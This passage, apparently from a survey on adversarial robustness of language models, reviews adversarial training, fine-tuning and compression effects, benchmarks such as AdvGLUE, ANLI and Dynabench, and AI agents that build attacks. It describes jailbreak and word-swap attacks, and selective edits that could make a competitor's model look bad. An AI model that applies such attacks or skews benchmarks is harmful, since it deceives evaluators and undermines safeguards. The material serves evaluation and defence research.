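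All of these attacks insert meaningless tokens and leave the original words unchanged. The study did not test synonyms, misspellings or paraphrases, so it does not show whether this kind of adversarial training would protect a model against TextFooler. A developer who releases an adversarially trained model would need to re-test it with types of attack that the training did not include.

### Whether attack or defence gains from scale

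Howe and colleagues also estimated how much compute an attacker would need per input to reach a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. With both amounts of compute on logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size, meaning that doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean an increase of only 41%. At any fixed model size, then, the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling their compute.

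With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack than smaller ones, which shifted the balance towards the defender. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

The projection depends on the trend continuing beyond 12 billion parameters and on the attacker using the same kind of search. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The low-compute attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured give another reason to doubt the projection, because the compute they needed rose much more slowly with model size. On the other hand, Howe and colleagues point out that some methods of adversarial training need less compute and could help the defender.

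The estimates are also uncertain. With 500 test examples, a 2% success rate means about ten successful attacks. Because of a programming error, the researchers undercounted the compute for attacks on the largest Pythia model, which strongly influences any trend with size. They corrected one set of results by hand.

### Successive fine-tunings

Many developers start from a model someone else has already fine-tuned. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects robustness, using ten models from BERT to Phi-2 and three tasks: detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. One copy of each model was trained only on 600 examples of the target task, while another was first trained on 12,000 examples of one of the other tasks and then on the target task. The researchers then ran fresh attacks with TextFooler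 and A2T, a gradient-based word-swapping attack.

The earlier fine-tuning increased the average attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Accuracy on clean text rose in 18 of the 30, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy could have missed the increase in attack success. The table shows some of the results in per cent, without and then with the earlier fine-tuning.

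| Model | Target task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gender bias | 76.3 → 79.1 | 39.7 → 47.8 | 46.0 → 41.3 |
| GPT-2-medium | Gender bias | 74.3 → 80.6 | 45.2 → 49.1 | 40.8 → 41.0 |
| BERT | Gender bias | 76.8 → 77.8 | 43.6 → 55.8 | 43.3 → 34.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Political bias | 70.8 → 71.7 | 35.5 → 47.4 | 45.7 → 37.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Gender bias | 80.7 → 81.7 | 50.3 → 46.3 | 40.1 → 43.8 |
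| Gemma 2B | Hate speech | 76.5 → 77.4 | 42.6 → 49.9 | 43.9 → 38.8 |
| Phi-2 | Political bias | 74.5 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 51.3 | 30.8 → 35.0 |

Whether the earlier fine-tuning made GPT-2-medium less robust depends on the measure. After fine-tuning, the attacks turned a larger share of its correct answers into wrong ones, but it also had more correct answers before the attacks, so its accuracy under attack hardly changed.

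Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer less from an earlier round of fine-tuning. On average across the three tasks, the earlier round raised the attack success rate by 14% in relative terms for BERT and 3% for BERT-large, and by 19% for RoBERTa and 12% for RoBERTa-large. In the GPT-2 family, the rises from the smallest model to the largest were 12%, 13%, 1% and 5%. However, the three models with over a billion parameters used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, so their results could reflect the method as well as their size. A model with a smaller rise can also still be vulnerable. Gemma 2B had the highest average attack success rate of all ten models, with and without the earlier fine-tuning.

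The task a model was fine-tuned on earlier may also affect its robustness. A2T succeeded against GPT-2-large on gender bias 25.4% of the time with no earlier fine-tuning, 19.0% after fine-tuning on political bias and 33.0% after fine-tuning on hate speech. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning can also make a general model much more robust if it has not already learned the task. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average relative degradation on perturbed programming tasks from 78.2% to 12.8%. Fine-tuning on perturbed examples reduced it further, to 8.2%. These results are compatible with those of Turbal and colleagues, who always compared two models that had both been trained on the target task.

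Developers also train chat models in several stages, and Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at each stage. For three kinds of attack, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded within ten queries.

| Last training stage completed | Gradient attack | Attack by another model | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 31 | 42 | 50 |
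| Training on preferred answers | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54 | 79 | 90 |

The model resisted attacks best after the first of these stages, but developers normally release the version from the last stage. Testing the earlier version would have badly underestimated how often attacks could make the released model comply. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training resisted two of the attacks better than the original did, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

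### Low-rank compression

Compression makes a trained model cheaper to run. One method, low-rank factorization, replaces a large matrix W of weights with the product of smaller ones:

W ≈ U · Σ · Vᵀ

Σ contains the r largest singular values, which measure how much the matrix scales inputs along different directions. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but if r is 500, its factors have only about 4 million.

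Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed Llama-2 13B with three methods based on singular value decomposition (SVD). Plain SVD keeps the largest singular values, FWSVD also accounts for each weight's importance, and BASEL is designed to keep the directions that carry the most relevant meaning. They then measured how many points lower each model's accuracy was on AdvGLUE++, a fixed collection of adversarial versions of GLUE questions, than on GLUE. The compression level is the share of the sum of singular values that remains, so 30% is the most severe level tested.

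| Model | Level | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | Uncompressed | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| BASEL | 70% | 3.5 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| BASEL | 50% | 13.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| BASEL | 30% | −0.6 | 2.0 | 17.7 |
| FWSVD | 70% | 15.4 | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| FWSVD | 50% | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| FWSVD | 30% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| SVD | 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| SVD | 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| SVD | 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |

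Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves adversarial robustness. Of the 27 results for compressed models, 19 show a smaller loss than that of the uncompressed model. But on MNLI, six of the nine compressed models lost more than the uncompressed model, and the loss did not change steadily with the level of compression on any task.

A more basic problem is that the paper reports only the accuracy lost, not the accuracy each model started with, so a small loss could mean that the model was guessing from the start. Other results in the paper suggest that compression had badly damaged the models. On two-way moral questions without worked examples, accuracy fell from 52.9% for the original model to between 5.0% and 7.5% at the 30% level, far below what guessing would achieve. With Qwen2.5-7B, compression to the 50% level reduced the accuracy loss on QQP from 63.4 points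 to 0.02, as would happen if the model gave nearly the same answer to every question.

The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation, citing earlier work that links greater robustness to a smaller ratio between a matrix's largest and smallest singular values. If the values run from 10 down to 0.1, the ratio is 100, and discarding everything below 1 reduces it to 10. But this calculation leaves out the discarded directions. A compressed model can no longer distinguish inputs that differ only in those directions, and it may need some of those distinctions to answer correctly.

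These results are too erratic to predict a compressed model's robustness from that of the original or of a version compressed to a different level. A useful test would report the compressed model's clean accuracy and run new attacks against it, because AdvGLUE++ only reuses existing ones.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested models compressed in each way on questions with 15 kinds of natural noise, including typing errors, slang and emojis. Reducing Llama-3-8B from 16 bits per weight to 4 hardly changed its accuracy on noisy questions. Reducing models to 2 bits per weight or pruning half of their weights clearly harmed performance, though pruning harmed larger models less.

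The paper also states that quantization enhances robustness, based mainly on how well the models' uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones rather than on higher accuracy on noisy questions. For a fixed amount of memory, however, 4-bit models were the most accurate under noise, because using fewer bits leaves room for a larger model. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits takes about as much memory as Qwen3-8B at 16 bits.

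Ayadi and colleagues found that the predictions of 4-bit models stayed close to those of the originals, while those of 2-bit models differed a lot. Robustness results for the original model are therefore more likely to hold at 4 bits than at 2. *UniComp* (2026) gives similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where the original model scores 100, the model's overall robustness was 97 to 99 after quantization to 4 or 8 bits and 73 to 93 after pruning. Most of the drop after pruning was on unfamiliar kinds of data, not on altered text.

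Even moderate quantization can make some models more robust and others less so. In *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), which tested attacks on models that write code, quantization generally made models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust but made Llama-8B and StarCoder-7B less robust.

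## Keeping adversarial benchmarks current: AdvGLUE, ANLI and Dynabench

Several of the results above come from stored collections of difficult questions, such as AdvGLUE and ANLI. These collections are easy to reuse and give every model the same test, but their makers chose the questions to defeat the models of their time. The collections' later history shows how much this choice affects newer models' scores.

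### Building AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, described in *Adversarial GLUE*, by combining 14 sources of adversarial text. It covers five GLUE tasks: SST-2, MNLI, QQP, QNLI and RTE. Five of the sources are attacks that change words, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Three reword whole sentences, and two add distractions such as random web addresses. The other four supply questions that people wrote or built from templates, including some from ANLI and some based on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

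The word-changing attacks searched for examples that fooled BERT, RoBERTa or an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The automatically generated examples then went through three filters:

1. Keep an example only if it also fools the other two models.
2. Discard word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For sentence-level attacks, keep the examples that an automatic score rates closest to the original.
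3. Show each remaining example to five people. Keep it only if at least four agree on the label and that label matches the original.

Very little survived. On SST-2, TextFooler's average success rate against the three models was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after it.

The paper's summary says that around 90% of the automatic examples change the meaning or mislead people, but its own breakdown suggests a lower figure. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, but an example that fails to fool a second model can still be valid. Of the examples that reached the human annotators, 30–40% failed because too few people agreed on a label, and another 20–30% because they agreed on a different one. So 50–70% of the examples that people checked were unusable, which is still high enough to support the case for Gupta and colleagues' stricter attack success rate.

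The table shows the first scores in per cent. The last two columns cover AdvGLUE's typing errors and the questions it took from ANLI.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Typing errors | ANLI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 16.6 |
| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 17.1 |
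| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 22.8 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on all five tasks, in part because the filters had kept only examples that fooled another copy of BERT. Adversarial training did not help consistently. One method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2% to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%.

Wang and colleagues published about a tenth of the questions and kept the other 4,978 hidden. Researchers had to upload their model to a testing service to get a score on the hidden questions.

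### AdvGLUE++ and the aiXamine scores

AdvGLUE++ has 38,054 examples and used five word-level attacks on three later models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. The April 2025 version of *aiXamine*, a platform for testing the safety and security of language models, reports scores for 16 models on both collections. The averages below are calculated from its scores on the five tasks, and all figures are percentages.

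| Model | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE++ average | AdvGLUE, RTE only | AdvGLUE++, RTE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8 | 57.6 | 91.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6 | 55.8 | 87.7 | 47.8 |
| Grok 3 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 90.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 90.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 46.6 | 81.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 26.9 | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.4 | 16.2 | 56.8 | 21.0 |
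| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 10.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The RTE scores suggest that models may do worse on AdvGLUE++ because some of its examples are mislabelled, though attacks on newer models could also be finding more serious weaknesses. The four leading models got 88–91% on AdvGLUE's version of RTE, which people had checked, but only 43–48% on the AdvGLUE++ version, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

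Wrong labels could produce this pattern. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the altered texts correctly, but a fraction q of the stored labels is wrong. Its score is then 0.9 · (1 − q) + 0.1 · q, or 47% if q is 54%. That fraction is high, but the attack's search tends to select examples with wrong labels. If an edit changes the correct answer and the attacked model changes its answer to match, the search records the new answer as an error and keeps the example. Some of the errors are probably real, and a human check of a few hundred examples would show how many.

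*aiXamine* concludes that training on reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1 seems to degrade robustness. The two Qwen models trained on 800,000 of these examples had the worst overall scores, while DeepSeek Chat had the best.

The scores are too low to support that conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter model got 0.0% on both RTE and SST-2 in AdvGLUE, although always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. Most likely, the scoring program did not recognise its answers. The prompt asked for exactly "yes" or "no" on RTE, while these models learned to write out their reasoning first. Even the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B scored well below chance on most tasks. Without scores on unaltered questions, there is no way to tell a loss of robustness from a failure to follow the answer format. Liu and colleagues' Qwen results had the same problem.

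DeepSeek Chat's 76.8% is also weak evidence that robustness has improved since DeBERTa scored 60.9% in 2021. *aiXamine* used only 576 AdvGLUE questions, about the number in the public part, so the two models probably answered different questions. DeBERTa had also been fine-tuned on each task, while the newer models worked from a prompt.

### ANLI's three rounds

People wrote the ANLI questions to make a model fail. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a second sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. Nobody altered an existing question, so ANLI has no clean version and can be used to measure accuracy but not relative degradation.

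In the first round, the writers tried to fool a BERT-large model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second and third, they tried to fool an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models that were also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third used a wider range of sources.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynabench* that the best models of the time scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI but no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds of ANLI. GPT-3, given a few worked examples, was barely better than guessing. The best scores in later tests by Gupta and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues were still only 49.6% on the third round and 57.2% on ANLI as a whole. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so it is unclear how difficult ANLI is for current models.

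### How Dynabench works

Dynabench turned ANLI's method into a public web platform, initially for four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a text, classifying sentiment and detecting hate speech. The process has four steps:

1. A writer enters an example with its correct label and immediately sees the target model's prediction and confidence.
2. The writer can explain why the label is correct and what might have misled the model.
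3. Other people check the examples that fooled the model.
4. Researchers train a stronger model on the new examples, and the next round begins.

The main measure is the validated model error rate, the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the number of examples submitted. It depends on the writers' skill as well as on the model, so it could fall because the writers ran out of ideas.

There is some evidence that the method improves models on examples from outside the platform. Over four rounds on hate speech, the target models' error rate fell, and the last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate test. However, training a question-answering model only on adversarial examples made it worse on ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary examples avoided this.

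Kiela and colleagues had also started a fourth round of ANLI, targeting two architectures so that the questions would depend less on one model's weaknesses. It is unclear whether Dynabench is still collecting examples in 2026.

### How a fixed test set ages

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give an example from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus scored 91.3% on GPQA and Qwen Plus scored 90.4%, but they were more than 20 points apart on a harder successor to it.

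The highest achievable score on adversarial questions may be below 100%, because people disagree about some of the answers. In AdvGLUE, one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 85–92% of the filtered examples, depending on the task. Agreement on RTE was 92%, so the leading models, which score 88–91%, have little room for improvement.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and the model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Public test questions are easy to collect by accident, and Dynabench is designed to turn its old examples into training data.

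Contamination can make a model look more or less robust than it is. A model that has memorised the adversarial questions looks more robust, while one that has memorised only the clean originals may look less robust, because memorisation raises its accuracy on the originals more than on the altered versions. Both kinds of contamination are possible with AdvGLUE, which consists of altered questions from a public part of GLUE.

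Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a simple test to estimate how much contamination could matter in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defences. Other researchers had already broken some of these defences. Giving an agent the paper describing the successful attack did not significantly improve its success rate. An agent that could not use the solution when given it would hardly have benefited from seeing it in training. A more capable model might use it well, so this test needs repeating with each generation of models.

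A test can become outdated even if it is uncontaminated and leaves room for higher scores, because old examples can miss a newer model's own weaknesses, as Mitra's comparison of replayed and fresh attacks on Gemma showed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which concerns refusals, acknowledges that some of its attacks are several years old and may have worked better on the models of that time.

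### Why the target model is at a disadvantage

A test set built against one model is biased against that model, even if every question is valid. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of the same 1,000 questions right, and there are 50 questions that both get wrong. On a test set of the 100 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, entirely because of how the questions were selected. Using B's errors instead would reverse the ranking.

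On AdvGLUE as a whole, RoBERTa scored 8.5 points higher than ELECTRA. But on the 193 questions from ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool BERT and RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 10.4 points lower than ELECTRA, and BERT had the lowest score of all six models. Being the target does not always decide which model scores lower, since RoBERTa beat ELECTRA on AdvGLUE's word-level examples even though those attacks had also targeted RoBERTa.

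The same problem can arise when researchers choose the attacks instead of the questions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tried various attack settings on three models and kept the most effective. It warns that the results may make one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, look worse than it is.

The choice of target model matters more for some attacks than for others. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) attacked 285 MMLU questions, targeting Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in turn. With ordinary attacks, the average difference in accuracy loss between the target and the other two models rarely exceeded five percentage points. They then added a rule that kept an edit only if the target failed and the other models still answered correctly. They report that these selective attacks can substantially change a ranking, so someone could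 use seemingly harmless edits to make a competitor's model look bad.

The ordinary attacks may have been unfair even though they caused similar losses across models. One of the two was BAE, which Gupta and colleagues found especially likely to change the correct answer. An edit that spoils a question will lower every model's score by a similar amount, as may have happened with Kostić and colleagues' reworded MMLU questions.

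### Ways to renew a benchmark

The table compares the cost of six remedies and their effect on comparisons over time.

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Running attack programs again on each new model | Compute, and people to check labels | Each model gets different questions, so the attack and its budget must stay the same |
| New rounds of human writing | About $1 per example for ANLI, and more as models improve | Scores from different rounds are not comparable |
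| Private questions | A secure testing service | Good until models outgrow the questions |
| Questions matched to each model's limit | Many repeated answers from a set of reference models | All models share a scale if they find the same questions hard |
| Success reported against attack compute | Longer attacks and careful accounting | Good for the same attack, but a new attack means testing the old models again |
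| AI agents that build attacks | $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in 2025 | Scores also change when the agents improve |

Running attacks again is the most direct way to deal with outdated examples. Existing toolkits such as PromptBench (2023) make this fairly easy, although Liu and colleagues used only its stored adversarial instructions. Toolkits can also fail without anyone noticing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack programs without checking that they work, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that published success rates could not always be reproduced.

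New test questions can preserve a benchmark's ranking of models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used a language model to write new tests for 28 programming tasks from an existing security benchmark. The new tests ranked the models in the same order as the original expert-written tests, and in 11 of the 28 tasks they checked for the same weakness more thoroughly. The study covers insecure code rather than altered text, but a similar comparison would be a useful check on any regenerated robustness benchmark.

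Human writers produce more varied questions than attack programs, but their work becomes expensive as models improve. If each attempt fools the model with probability p, a writer needs 1/p attempts per error on average, so a writer who succeeds one time in a hundred needs a hundred attempts. In ANLI's later rounds, paid online workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. Kiela and colleagues suggest using expert linguists as models get harder to fool, and testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as the latest. ANLI's examples cost roughly twice as much as SNLI's ($0.50) and about one and a half times as much as MNLI's ($0.64), but they may remain useful for longer.

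Keeping test questions private prevents contamination, but a benchmark can still become outdated in other ways. Private questions are also awkward to use with commercial models, because a company will not upload its model to an outside testing service, and testing through the company's own service means sending it the questions. This may be why later studies use AdvGLUE's small public part.

### Questions at the limit of a model's ability

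Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, looks for questions that a model passes about half the time. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of passing, P, is 50%. The information one answer provides about θ is proportional to P · (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0475 when P is 95%. A question the model has a 50% chance of passing is therefore about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of passing.

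Wang and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of several hundred questions by having each of nine open models answer every question 40 times. A new model then answers questions whose difficulty is close to its estimated ability. If it is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search program builds new questions near its limit. The reference models answer those too, which places the new questions on the existing difficulty scale.

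The scale was fairly stable. Leaving out any one reference model changed that model's estimated ability by at most 0.082 units, where one unit changes the pass rate by about 23 percentage points near a 50% pass rate. Estimates outside the reference range were much less reliable. Different sets of questions put Falcon-H1R-7B's ability to refuse harmful requests anywhere between 3.12 and 4.91, while the strongest reference model was at 1.05.

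The same nine reference models can extend the scale only up to a limit. At a difficulty of 3.3, the strongest model would pass about 10% of the time, or 4 times in 40. At a difficulty of 6, it would pass 0.7% of the time and most likely fail all 40 attempts, so the question's difficulty would be unknown and new reference models would be needed.

The researchers tested refusals, instruction following and resistance to user pressure, not perturbed questions. Adapting the method to perturbed questions would require difficulty estimates for both the clean and altered versions, since a question can be hard because of its subject or its misspellings. The formula also assumes that the same questions are harder for every model. Adversarial examples often break this assumption, because a search against one model finds that model's particular weaknesses.

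### Attack budgets and AI attackers

A success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't show how much effort the attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one that fails on the first attempt and one that fails only on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack has a 100% success rate against both. The researchers instead plot success against the compute used, counting the attacked model, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges the answers. They estimate that running a model once takes about 2 · N · L operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens.

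They summarise each curve by the compute needed for a 50% success rate. Against the version of Tulu 3 trained on preferred answers, the gradient attack needed 521 trillion operations, the attack by another model 80 trillion and the template attack 41 trillion, so the model's resistance varied by a factor of about 13. These figures concern refusals, but the measure would work just as well for wrong answers.

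Even a carefully stated budget becomes outdated when attacks improve. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. Tuning settings alone also made some existing attacks much stronger. If researchers test an old model with an old attack and a new model with a better one, the new model may look weaker even if it is more robust.

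AI agents might also take over the difficult work of designing adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 51 real defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. Another agent broke 75% of the exercises but only about 13% of the real defences. Agents often failed to get the defence's code running in a usable form, and they could not work around masked gradients.

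The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* later reported higher scores. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two were almost equal on the exercises. These agents are now several generations old, so current ones can probably do more. Even so, an agent's failure to break a defence does not show that the defence works. Nobody seems to have built a similar benchmark for text.

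### A re-test procedure

No single remedy gives both an up-to-date test and a fair comparison with older models. A re-test can combine a fixed set of questions with fresh attacks and report the two results separately.

1. **Fixed core.** Keep a set of human-checked questions, in clean and altered versions, with some held back from publication. Include examples made against several different architectures and some natural noise. Record the exact model version, date, prompt and answer-reading program. The core should be large, because at an accuracy of 70%, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 9 points and 500 give about 4.
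2. **Reference models.** Save a few open-weight models and test them alongside every new one. When the core becomes too easy, run the old and new cores on these same models so that readers can relate the two sets of scores.
3. **Controls.** Check that the attack program still gets the expected result on an old model such as BERT. Ask the unaltered questions twice to measure random changes in the answers, and try random edits to see whether the search does any better than chance.
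4. **Fresh attacks.** Attack the new model directly, with at least one attack adapted to its architecture. State the number of queries, the compute and the largest change allowed, and report success at several budgets. Run the same attacks on the reference models.
5. **Label checks.** Have several people judge a random sample of the successful examples, mixed with unaltered questions, without knowing the original labels. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time but only 70% of the sampled examples keep their correct answer, the corrected success rate is 42%.

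The fixed core takes little enough compute to run on every new version of a model. Testers should add fresh attacks when the tokenizer, architecture or reasoning method changes, or when the model is further fine-tuned or heavily compressed. For a model behind a commercial service, a switch to a new snapshot or a sudden shift in its token probabilities is a good reason to repeat the core. Testers should also retest an unchanged model when a much stronger attack is published.
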